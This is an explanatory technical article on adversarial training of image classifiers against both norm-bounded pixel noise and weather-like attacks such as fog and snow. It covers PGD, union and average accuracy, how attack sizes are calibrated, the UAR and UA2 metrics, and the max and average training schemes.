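# Adversarial training against several attack families at once: weather-like and norm-bounded attacks

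## Adversarial training and what it means to resist several attacks

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "stop sign". Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it labels a collection of example pictures mostly correctly. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters the pictures before each adjustment so that the network mislabels them, and the network then learns from the altered pictures with their true labels. Most work on the method uses one kind of alteration, usually faint noise on the pixels. Training one network against several kinds at once, for instance pixel noise together with simulated fog and snow, is harder.

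### Adversarial examples and the changes an attacker may make

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly. The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier of that period, labels a photograph "panda", then labels it "gibbon" after a change too small to see, according to the caption in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Finding such a change takes little computation. A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss shows in which direction a small change to each pixel would raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the same tiny amount in that direction. This single step made one 2014 network mislabel 89.4% of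 the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

An attacker with no limits could simply swap the panda for a picture of a gibbon, so any claim of robustness needs an allowed set: the altered versions of an image that count as fair. An attack family is the allowed set of one kind of attack up to a stated size. For pixel noise the size is a norm, a single number that measures how large a change is. Three norms are in common use. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes over all pixels, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change. Take a grey image of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 255:

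| Change to the four pixels | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −2, +2, −2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 0, 0, +5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An L-infinity limit of 3 permits the first change and forbids the second. An L1 limit of 6 does the reverse.

On real images the gap is much wider. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses limits of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Its main test set, CIFAR-10, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, each photograph represented by 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity limit but gives an L1 norm of about 96, eight times the L1 limit. An L1 attack can change twelve of the numbers from 0 to 1, and each of those changes is about 32 times the L-infinity limit. The two limits therefore allow sets of changes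 that have little in common, even though both kinds would ordinarily be called small pixel changes.

Weather-like attacks put no norm limit on how much the pixels change. The attacker adjusts the settings of a program that draws fog or snow over the picture, which can change individual pixels a great deal while the scene stays recognisable. The literature often calls these attacks "semantic", a loose label that also covers blur, image compression and other changes without a norm bound in pixel space.

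### How projected gradient descent finds an attack

Knowing the allowed set does not tell the attacker which member of it will fool the model. The standard search procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of adversarial training. For L-infinity noise it repeats one update:

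$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\right)$$

Here δ is the current change to the image, α is the step size, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss at the altered image, and Π returns the result to the allowed set. The search begins at a random point inside the set. (The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs: he wants the loss high.)

Suppose the procedure can change a pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, moves in steps of 3, and starts by randomly brightening one pixel by 4. If more brightness would raise the loss, the first step increases the change to 7. The next step would take it to 10, which is over the limit, so the projection reduces it to 8. Because the other pixels have also changed, the gradient at this pixel may now have the opposite sign, and the following step would then lower the change to 5. The procedure stops after a fixed number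 of steps, often ten during training, and returns the altered image.

Other norms need different steps. For L2, the attacker moves a fixed length along the gradient itself, then shrinks the total change if it exceeds the allowed length. For L1, the textbook step changes only one pixel value at a time, which is very slow. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) introduces a version that changes many at once. Fog and snow attacks use gradient steps to adjust the settings of the simulated weather.

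PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change, but Mądry and colleagues found evidence that it comes close. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture does not cover attacks that use no gradients. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier on all three norms using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it appeared to resist gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks. Its accuracy fell to about 52% when they added gradient-free attacks. Any accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it.

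### Training as minimising a worst case

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Write A(x) for the allowed set around an image x, y for its true label, θ for the weights and f with subscript θ for the classifier. The objective, in a notation that covers fog as well as noise, is:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\right]$$

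In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ with the highest loss. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that make this highest loss, averaged over the images, as low as possible. For an L-infinity family, A(x) contains every image that differs from x by at most ε at each pixel. For a fog family, it contains every version of x that the fog program can generate within its limits.

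In practice, training alternates between the two problems. PGD attacks a batch of images with the weights held fixed, and the trainer then updates the weights as if the attacked images were ordinary training data. This is justified by Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, note that the theorem does not strictly apply, because PGD only approximates the maximum, but that the method works well empirically.

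Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to attack, but the protection is partial and accuracy on unattacked images falls. In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) still starts from the same method, PGD training. Its model trained only against L-infinity attacks classifies 85.5% of unattacked images correctly, and 51.0% under L-infinity attack.

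### Why resistance to one family may not carry over

The objective includes loss only on inputs inside A(x). If a fogged image lies outside the L-infinity set, training on L-infinity noise does not directly train the network to handle it. Some resistance may carry over by chance or because the two attack families disturb the same image features, but the mathematics does not guarantee it.

A model adversarially trained against one attack family can remain vulnerable to others. In Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, a model trained against L-infinity attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity attack but only 16.4% under L1 attack, where a model trained against L1 attacks reached 66.2%. A model trained against small rotations and shifts of the image kept 82.5% accuracy under those changes but 0.0% under L-infinity noise. Neither comparison includes weather-like attacks, so the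 results don't show how accurate these models would be under fog.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) attacked a range of adversarially trained models with both pixel noise and weather-like attacks. A model's score against fog had a low correlation with its scores against the norm-bounded attacks. This early evidence suggests that a network's resistance to pixel noise is a poor guide to its resistance to adversarial fog.

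### The union of several families

A vehicle's camera operates in real fog, and an attacker may also be able to alter the pixels in its images. The operator would want one model that handles both, because nobody can know in advance which will affect the next image.

Combining two classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, is not an obvious solution, because the system needs a way to choose which prediction to use. Tramèr and Boneh warn that such an ensemble may be robust to neither kind.

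The requirement has a compact form. If A₁(x), A₂(x) and so on are the allowed sets of the different families, the model must withstand their union:

$$A_\cup(x) = A_1(x) \cup A_2(x) \cup \dots \cup A_K(x)$$

For each image, the attacker picks one family and then the most damaging change within it. The attacker can use fog on one image and L-infinity noise on the next, but cannot put noise on top of fog, because an image with both generally belongs to neither set. Mixtures are a separate and sometimes stronger threat. Replacing A(x) with the union in the training objective gives the multi-family version of adversarial training. Training schemes differ in how they approximate the maximum over the union. Some attack every image with every family, while others use one family per step.

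### Clean, per-family, average and union accuracy

Accuracy can be measured in several ways when there are several attack families. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the model classifies correctly. Per-family accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when every image is attacked using one given family. Average accuracy is the mean of the per-family figures. Union accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every family, so an image counts as an error if any attack on it succeeds.

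Ten images and three families show how far the last two can part. Suppose a model produces these results:

| Images | Unattacked | L-infinity | Fog | Snow | Right under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | right | wrong | right | right | no |
| 4, 5 | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 6 | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 7, 8, 9 | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
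| Accuracy | 90% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 30% |

The average accuracy is (60 + 70 + 80) / 3 = 70%. The union accuracy is 30%, because each family mostly fools the model on different images. An attacker who can choose the family therefore defeats the model on 70% of images.

Suppose the per-family accuracies stay the same, but the model now misclassifies images 1, 2, 3 and 10 under L-infinity noise, images 1, 2 and 10 under fog, and images 1 and 10 under snow. The average is still 70%, but the model classifies six images correctly under every attack, so the union accuracy doubles to 60%. It cannot go higher, because an image counts towards the union only if the model classifies it correctly under L-infinity noise too, and it does so for only six images.

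The general argument is the same. Let c with subscripts k and i be 1 if the model is right on image i under family k, and 0 otherwise. With N images, for any family j:

$$\text{union accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_k c_{k,i} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{j,i} = \text{accuracy under family } j$$

This holds for every j, so it holds for the family with the lowest accuracy. No experiment is needed to establish the bound, as *S2O* (2026), a paper on regularising adversarial training, also points out. In practice, a single weak family limits union accuracy, however well the model does on the rest.

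An adversarially trained model's errors under different attacks can overlap only partly or almost completely. The L-infinity model of Dai and colleagues averages 48.7% accuracy over twelve attack families, including snow, but its union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack, is 1.3%. Its accuracy on the worst single family, a spatial warping of the image, is 6.3%, so part of the drop to 1.3% comes from different attacks succeeding on different images. One CIFAR-10 model that Tramèr and Boneh trained on both L-infinity and L1 noise scored 65.7% and 62.5% on the two families and 61.1% on their union, so most images misclassified under either attack were misclassified under both. Per-family accuracies cannot show whether errors from noise and fog overlap as much as errors from two kinds of noise.

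Whether the union or the average is the better measure depends on the threat. Tramèr and Boneh regard the union as more natural for security, where an opponent will look for the weakest point, and think the average shows more clearly how resistance to one attack family trades off against resistance to another. The two measures can rank models differently. Of two models they trained on L-infinity noise and rotations using different schemes, one scored higher on the average (73.0% to 72.4%) and the other on the union (65.7% to 65.2%). They tested on 1,000 images, so these small differences may well be due to chance.

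An average also depends on the weights chosen. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues give each of three norm-bounded families a weight of 6 and each of eighteen other families, including fog and snow, a weight of 1. The norm-bounded families therefore make up half of the average, and fog makes up 1/36. Union accuracy needs no weights, but it depends on which families are included and on the size of each attack. Adding or enlarging a family can lower a model's score but cannot raise it, so a union accuracy of 61% over two families is not directly comparable with one of 1.3% over twelve.

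## How fog and snow attacks are built and how their sizes are matched to pixel noise

Training or testing against both fog and pixel noise requires a size for each attack, but the two sizes have no common unit. An L-infinity limit is measured in brightness levels, while a fog size such as 2048 is a setting that has meaning only within the program that draws the fog. Researchers therefore have to decide how much fog counts as equal to a given amount of noise, and every later accuracy figure depends on that decision.

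Kang and colleagues built fog and snow attacks for their 2019 paper and changed them in a 2023 revision. Wang and colleagues took 17 of their 21 attack families, including fog and snow, from Kang and colleagues' suite.

### Hidden settings instead of pixels

In the 2023 revision, Kang and colleagues give all their attacks one form. A function A takes an image x and a list of hidden settings d, and returns the altered image:

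$$x' = A(x, d), \qquad \|d\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The norm is either L2 or L-infinity. Pixel noise is the special case A(x, d) = x + d, where d is the change to each pixel. For fog, d holds the numbers that shape the fog.

PGD then works on d. With an L-infinity limit, one update is:

$$d^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(d^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_d L\big(f_\theta(A(x, d^{(t)})), y\big)\right)$$

At each step the program draws the weather with the current settings and the classifier labels the result. The gradient of the loss runs back through the classifier to the pixels, as it does for noise, and then further back through the drawing program to the settings. By the chain rule:

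$$\nabla_d L = J^{\top}\, \nabla_{x'} L$$

J is the table of how much each pixel changes when each setting changes. It exists only if the renderer is differentiable, meaning that a slightly different setting gives a slightly different picture. A renderer that rounds its values, or switches a snowflake on or off, gives the attacker no useful direction in which to change the settings. Fog, snow and JPEG effects already existed as tests of ordinary image damage, but Kang and colleagues had to change how they are generated to make them work with PGD.

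The 2019 attacks differ from this scheme in two ways. First, the attacker picks a wrong label at random and lowers the loss for that label, instead of raising the loss for the true one. An attacker who accepts any wrong label would usually succeed more often, so the 2019 accuracies would probably be lower against such an attacker. Second, the settings for fog, snow and Gabor noise cover the same range at every size, and ε controls the strength of the effect elsewhere in the program. Fog sizes run into the thousands in 2019 and stay below 1 in 2023, so the two are not comparable.

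### Fog, snow and Gabor noise

The fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, a 1982 graphics routine that makes cloudy textures from random numbers. It starts with a value at each corner of a square. The centre gets the average of the four corners plus a random offset, and the midpoint of each side gets the average of its neighbours plus another offset. With corners at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, and an offset of +0.1 sets the centre to 0.6. These new points divide the square into four smaller ones, and the routine repeats on each with smaller offsets until every pixel has a value, which determines how thick the fog is there.

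The attack uses gradient steps to choose the values that would otherwise be random. Values set early change the fog over a large part of the picture, while those set late change it over only a few pixels. The attacker could thicken the fog over a dog's head and thin it over the grass, if that misleads the classifier. The result still looks like fog because each point still depends on an average of its neighbours.

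The snow attack starts with a grid that is empty except for numbers in a few random cells. A filter turns each number into a small flake, and the program lays the flakes over the image. In the 2023 version, the attacker adjusts only the numbers, which set each flake's brightness, and the flakes' random positions stay fixed. In the 2019 version, the attacker also adjusts the flakes' direction. Flake brightness in that version follows an exponential distribution (many faint flakes, few bright ones), and Kang and colleagues say this makes the attack fast and differentiable.

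The optimised snow in their 2019 examples is lighter than the random snow it started from, but more harmful. The 2023 revision gives results for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, without adversarial training. Its accuracy was 75.2% on unattacked photographs, 74.8% with random flake brightness, and 3.1% after gradient steps had set the brightness.

Models can rank in opposite orders under random and adversarial versions of these effects. Without optimisation, the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy over eight of the attacks, and one adversarially trained on L2 noise averaged 43.2%. With optimisation, the ordinary model fell to 1.6% and the L2-trained one to 13.9%. Good accuracy in simulated ordinary snow is therefore weak evidence of good accuracy in adversarial snow, and vice versa.

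Gabor noise covers the picture with patches of parallel stripes that fade towards the edges of each patch. The program works much like the one for snow, although Gabor noise does not imitate weather. In the 2019 version, the attacker adjusts properties of the stripes, such as orientation and bandwidth. In the 2023 version, the attacker adjusts the numbers in a sparse grid, and a filter turns each number into a striped patch.

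### JPEG and elastic warping

The JPEG attack changes the compressed form of the image. JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, each with a coefficient. PGD changes these coefficients within an L-infinity limit, and the attack then rounds them and converts them back to pixels. Since rounding has no useful gradient, the attack replaces it with a differentiable approximation.

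Elastic warping moves parts of the image by giving each pixel position a small displacement vector. The new pixel takes its colour from the point in the original where the vector ends, or from a blend of neighbouring pixels if that point falls between them. The program smooths the vectors so that nearby parts of the image move together. In the 2019 version, the size limit applies to the vectors before smoothing.

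For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Kang and colleagues (2023) use these limits:

| Family | What d holds | Norm of d | Low, medium and high size | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise | pixel changes | L-infinity | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 50 |
| Fog | diamond-square values | L-infinity | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 80 |
| Snow | brightness of single flakes | L2 | 10, 15, 25 | 100 |
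| Gabor | entries of a sparse grid | L-infinity | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 100 |
| JPEG | wave coefficients | L-infinity | 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 | 80 |
| Elastic | displacement arrows | L2 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 100 |

### Why a limit on the settings does not limit the pixels

The medium fog limit of 0.5 and the medium noise limit of 4/255 both use the L-infinity norm, but they bound different quantities, so the fact that one is about 32 times the other has no meaning.

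Even within the fog family, equal changes in d can have very different effects. Suppose that raising one early diamond-square value brightens 10,000 pixels by 0.1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that raising one late value by the same amount brightens a single pixel by 0.1. The L2 norm of the pixel change is 10 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. With elastic warping, the effect also depends on the image. For the same d, a one-pixel shift leaves a plain blue sky unchanged but changes every pixel of a fine black-and-white checkerboard by the maximum amount.

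A small pixel norm roughly guarantees that the picture still shows the same thing, but a small d does not, so people have to check the images. In the 2023 study by Kang and colleagues, human raters chose the right label for 95.4% of unattacked images, 93.4% of those with Gabor noise and 90.0% of those with snow. They marked 3.2% of the snow images as corrupted or ambiguous, compared with 4.2% of the unattacked images. Snow at that size therefore leaves most pictures recognisable, but the study did not include fog.

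### Matching sizes through specialists

Accuracy might put fog and noise on one scale if pixel distance cannot. The 2019 method uses specialists, which are models adversarially trained on only one attack family. It counts fog and noise as matched when a fog specialist keeps about as much accuracy under the fog as an L-infinity specialist keeps under the noise.

An undefended model would be a poor choice for matching attack sizes. In a 2019 post for OpenAI, Kang and colleagues show that an attack with a large limit uses all of it only against a strong defence. An undefended model fails after a much smaller change, so attacks with quite different limits can look equally strong. They also warn that testing too narrow a range of sizes can reverse a conclusion. One model trained on L2 noise seemed to resist elastic warping at small sizes, but tests at larger sizes showed that its resistance had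 not carried over.

The procedure for ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet class, has four steps:

1. Find the lower end of the range: the largest size at which a specialist stays within 3 points of 87%, the accuracy of an ordinary model on unattacked images.
2. Find the upper end: the smallest size that either pushes a specialist below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
3. Train specialists at sizes that double from the lower end to the upper end. For each test size, record the best accuracy that any of them reaches, whatever size it trained on.
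4. Keep the six test sizes whose recorded accuracies come closest to the six for L-infinity noise, measured by the sum of the absolute differences.

For Gabor noise, doubling from 6.25 to 3200 gives ten candidate sizes and so 210 possible sets of six. The results for the families that matter most here were:

| Family | | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
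| | specialist accuracy | 84.6% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 66.9% | 40.1% | 12.9% |
| Fog | size | 128 | 256 | 512 | 2048 | 4096 | 8192 |
| | specialist accuracy | 85.8% | 83.8% | 79.0% | 68.4% | 67.9% | 64.7% |
| Snow | size | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| | specialist accuracy | 84.0% | 81.1% | 77.7% | 65.6% | 59.5% | 41.2% |

The L-infinity sizes are in brightness levels, so 8 means 8/255. The first four sizes match well, with the fog figures within 3 points of the L-infinity figures and the snow figures within 2. Noise of size 8, fog of size 2048 and snow of size 2 are about equally hard for models trained against them.

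The match fails at the two largest sizes. At the sixth size, the fog specialist keeps 64.7% accuracy and the L-infinity specialist keeps 12.9%, a gap of almost 52 points. Fog accuracy hardly changes when the size increases fourfold from 2048 to 8192. It never comes near 25%, so presumably human confusion, not specialist accuracy, set the upper limit for fog. No stronger fog would have both matched noise of size 32 and left the picture readable.

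Much of the research on training against many attacks uses CIFAR-10. The code that Kang, Sun and colleagues released with the 2019 paper also includes matched sizes for this dataset, but only for norm-bounded, JPEG and elastic attacks. The 2023 revision adds fog and snow at low, medium and high levels, but these levels were not matched through specialists.

### UAR, a score relative to a specialist

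The specialist accuracies also serve as the denominator of a score, UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness). For a model M and an attack family A with sizes ε₁ to ε₆, Kang and colleagues define:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A, M) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under attack, and ATA (adversarial training accuracy) is the best specialist accuracy at that size, as in the table above. Suppose a model scores 80, 70, 55, 30, 20 and 15% at the six fog sizes. These scores add up to 270 and the fog specialist figures add up to 449.6, so the UAR is about 60. The same six accuracies under L-infinity noise would give a UAR of about 74, because the L-infinity specialist figures add up to only 362.8.

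A UAR near 100 means the model does about as well as one trained against that attack. A specialist can score below 100 on its own family because ATA uses the best accuracy among several specialists at each attack size. In the 2019 paper, the highest L-infinity UAR among the L-infinity specialists was 89.1, and the ordinary model scored 7.3.

Dividing by the specialist's accuracy compensates for part of the mismatch at large sizes, but it also makes the largest size count more for some attacks than for others. A model that equals the specialists everywhere earns about 14% of its fog score at the largest size, but less than 4% of its L-infinity score. Failure under the heaviest fog therefore lowers the score more than failure under the heaviest noise. UAR measures accuracy relative to the specialists' accuracy, so a score of 60 does not mean that the model classifies 60% of foggy images correctly.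 Readers also cannot calculate union accuracy from UAR scores.

The 2019 benchmark averages UAR over six families: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. Kang and colleagues meant these six only for testing and advise against reporting the average for a model trained on any of them. A model trained on fog can still have a fog UAR, but it then measures how well the model was prepared for a known attack.

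### UA2, a plain average without fog

The 2023 revision replaces UAR with UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy), which drops the specialists:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f) = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A, f)$$

The sum covers eight core attacks, each at one fixed size: JPEG, elastic, Gabor, snow, and four that overlay wood-grain rings, imitate a glitching screen, scatter coloured polygons or pixelate the image. UA2 is an average accuracy over these eight families, not a union accuracy. Kang and colleagues test a ConvNeXt model, a more recent kind of classifier, after L-infinity training. Its accuracy is 30.2% under snow, 47.9% under wood grain and 2.5% under the polygons, and averaging these with the other five figures gives a UA2 of 22.3%. Its union accuracy over the same eight attacks cannot exceed 2.5%.

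The core set includes snow but not fog. Fog is one of eleven extra attacks, which Kang and colleagues set aside for tuning defences and for fuller tests. UA2 therefore gives weather-like attacks one eighth of the weight, all of it through snow, and a high score shows nothing directly about fog. A developer who follows the suggested use may also have tuned a defence on fog, in which case fog no longer counts as a held-out family for that model. (How models do on fog and snow that they never trained on is the subject of a later section.)

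### Matching sizes on one starting model

Wang and colleagues, whose method CAS trains on one attack per step, calibrate without specialists. They start from a CIFAR-10 model that has already had adversarial training against L-infinity noise, and rescale each semantic attack until most of them leave this model between 20% and 60% accuracy. The rule for family k is:

$$\varepsilon_k = (\lambda_k + \mathrm{acc}_k)\,\varepsilon$$

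Here ε is the attack's original size, acc with subscript k is the model's accuracy under that attack, written as a fraction, and λ with subscript k is a constant chosen for the family. With λ = 0.6, for example, an accuracy of 80% gives a factor of 1.4, so the attack grows, while an accuracy of 10% gives a factor of 0.7, so it shrinks. Wang and colleagues repeat the adjustment until the accuracy falls within the range.

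The norm-bounded attacks keep their default sizes. The starting CIFAR-10 model averages 31.1% over the three norm-bounded families and 35.9% over the eighteen others, so the two groups begin roughly level. The starting model for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, was trained on L2 noise instead. It averages 14.2% over the same eighteen families, which is below the intended range.

This calibration takes much less compute than training a set of specialists for each of eighteen families. It also avoids attacks so strong that every model fails, or so weak that none does. But the sizes it sets depend on the weaknesses of one model. The rule enlarges attacks that L-infinity training happens to help against and shrinks the others. A starting model trained on fog would probably have led to larger fog sizes. The rule also does not establish what accuracy was possible. When a model ends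 up at 40% under fog, the training may have been poor, or the fog may have been so strong that even a specialist would have reached only 45%.

### What the choice of sizes does to a claim about the union

Two papers can both claim robustness to "fog and L-infinity noise" but cover different sets of images because they use different attack sizes. The sizes also determine which family limits the result. Suppose a model has to withstand noise of size 32 and fog of size 8192, the sixth sizes in the 2019 calibration. Its union accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy under the noise, and the best L-infinity specialist reaches only 12.9% there. Unless the combined model beats that specialist under noise, its union accuracy stays below 13% however well it handles fog, so the result mainly reflects robustness to noise. At the fourth sizes, where the specialists keep 66.9% and 68.4% accuracy, either family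 could be the limit, and union accuracy is informative about both.

Under Wang and colleagues' calibration, most semantic families start between 20% and 60%. This range is wide enough that one family can limit the union from the beginning. The paper's main results are weighted averages, which a single weak family affects much less.

Neither calibration controls whether the attacks fool a model on the same images. Two families matched at 67% accuracy can therefore give a union accuracy anywhere from 34% to 67%.

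### Whether PGD finds the worst fog

These sizes and scores assume that the attacker finds strong attacks within the allowed set. For norm-bounded noise on the CIFAR-10 and MNIST models of 2017, Mądry and colleagues found some evidence for this by restarting the attack many times. For fog and snow, Kang and colleagues claim only that PGD finds an approximate solution, so the true worst case may be worse.

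Some of their checks show that PGD is far better than guessing and that its results are stable. A randomised grid search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1% over the core attacks, while PGD reduced it to 7.2%. Different random starting points changed the UA2 of two models by about 0.1 points or less. In the 2019 paper, attacks with 50 steps gave nearly the same results as attacks with 200. These checks don't rule out that PGD stops at the same mediocre solution each time.

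PGD can overestimate the robustness of some models much more than others, as a test on pixel noise in the 2023 revision shows. DINOv2, a large image model pretrained without labels, had the highest UA2 of all the models tested, 27.7%. Under L-infinity noise of size 4/255, its accuracy was 15.3% with PGD but 0.0% with AutoAttack, a combination of stronger attacks. A ResNet-50 with L-infinity training had 38.9% accuracy with PGD and 33.8% with AutoAttack. Kang and colleagues suggest that future work use AutoAttack for comparison.

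Standard AutoAttack searches only norm-bounded pixel changes, so it can't provide this check for fog or snow. Wang and colleagues say they used it to evaluate all 21 families, so it is unclear how thoroughly their final tests searched for damaging fog. In the 2023 version of the snow attack, PGD never moves the flakes, so an attacker who tried several random layouts and kept the most damaging one would be stronger.

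This matters for interpreting the odd fog row in the 2019 calibration, where accuracy stays near 65% while the fog grows four times stronger. The trained model may really be able to classify images in heavy fog, or PGD may gain little from the extra strength because it searches badly at those sizes. The published figures fit both explanations. If the second is right, a better search would lower the fog specialist's accuracy, and the same procedure could match different fog sizes to a given amount of noise.

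## Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Once a size is set for each attack family, a trainer can attack the same photograph separately with L-infinity noise, fog and snow, which gives three altered copies and three losses. The network has one set of weights, so each update must account for all three losses. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this in 2019, the max scheme and the average scheme.

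### The two objectives

Let L with subscript k be the highest loss within family k:

$$L_k(\theta; x, y) = \max_{x' \in A_k(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)$$

With K families, the max scheme looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_k L_k(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

and the average scheme looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

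One training step of the max scheme goes as follows:

1. Hold the weights fixed and attack every image in the batch with every family.
2. For each image, keep the copy with the highest loss and discard the others.
3. Average the gradients of the kept copies and move the weights a small distance against the result.

The average scheme has the same first step, but it then keeps every copy, averages their gradients and moves the weights against that average. In effect, it trains on a data set K times as large.

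If each attack found the true worst case in its family, the max scheme would keep the copy that is the worst case in the union and, as Maini and colleagues point out, would solve the union objective exactly. In practice, PGD only approximates each worst case, and a weak attack on one family can make the scheme keep the wrong copy.

### One training step by hand

Suppose a batch has three images, and the attacks reach these losses (the numbers are invented):

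| Image | L-infinity | Fog | Snow | Copy the max scheme keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | L-infinity |
| B | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | fog |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | L-infinity |

Write g for the gradient of one copy's loss with respect to the weights. The max scheme uses three of the nine gradients:

$$g_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(g_{A,\infty} + g_{B,\text{fog}} + g_{C,\infty}\right)$$

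The average scheme uses all nine, each with a weight of 1/9:

$$g_{\text{avg}} = \tfrac{1}{9}\sum_{i \in \{A,B,C\}} \left(g_{i,\infty} + g_{i,\text{fog}} + g_{i,\text{snow}}\right)$$

Under the max scheme, L-infinity noise supplies two thirds of the update, fog one third and snow nothing, even though the trainer computed three snow attacks. Image B's fog and noise losses are almost equal, yet its noise copy has no influence on the update, and a tiny change in the weights could reverse the choice at the next step. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) say the motive for averaging is to avoid wasting attacks whose losses are nearly the same.

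Even with equal weights, some copies influence training more than others. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label, so a loss of 2.0 means a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 0.1 means about 90%. The size of the gradient with respect to the network's score for the true label is one minus this probability, which is 0.86 for noise on image A and 0.10 for snow on image C. The average scheme therefore also favours the copies that fool the network, but far less than the max scheme does.

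### The score behind each scheme, and how one family takes over

If the loss is an error count, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the max objective equals 1 minus the union accuracy and the average objective equals 1 minus the average accuracy. An error count has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth loss instead, and each scheme optimizes its accuracy only approximately.

The same update can lower the loss under the average scheme and raise it under the max scheme. Suppose an update would halve every fog loss in the table and raise every noise loss by 0.2. The average over the nine copies would fall from 0.76 to 0.72, but the mean of the three highest losses, which the max scheme minimises, would rise from 1.37 to 1.53. Averaging can therefore make a model worse against a family it already handles poorly, if its losses on the other families fall enough.

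The max scheme has a different weakness. On image A, the fog loss could rise from 0.4 to 1.9 without changing the objective, because the noise loss would still be higher. If noise has the highest loss on nearly every image, the max scheme is almost the same as training an L-infinity specialist, and the network can lose its resistance to fog and snow without raising the objective.

The size of each attack therefore matters a lot in this scheme. Noise of size 32 in the 2019 calibration, which defeated even the specialists on most images, would probably produce higher losses than fog of any size throughout training. The scheme partly corrects for this, because fog copies return to the update once their losses exceed the noise losses. But that only lowers the fog losses to the level of the worst family's, and only if the fog attack finds the high losses.

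Maini and colleagues saw this kind of takeover on MNIST with three norm-bounded families. Under the max scheme, the model drifted towards L-infinity robustness, and they had to stop training after the fourth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training images). They also restarted the L1 attack more often during training to make it stronger. They had to adjust the average scheme too, raising its L1 limit from 10 to 12. Even with a wide search over settings, only 10% of their max runs exceeded 40% union accuracy.

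### Tramèr and Boneh's comparison with specialists

The experiments that compare these schemes use norm-bounded noise and, in some of Tramèr and Boneh's tests, small rotations and shifts of the image. None of them include fog or snow. Rotation is the closest of these to a weather-like attack, since no norm limits the pixel change, but it has only a few settings and far less spatial detail than adversarial fog.

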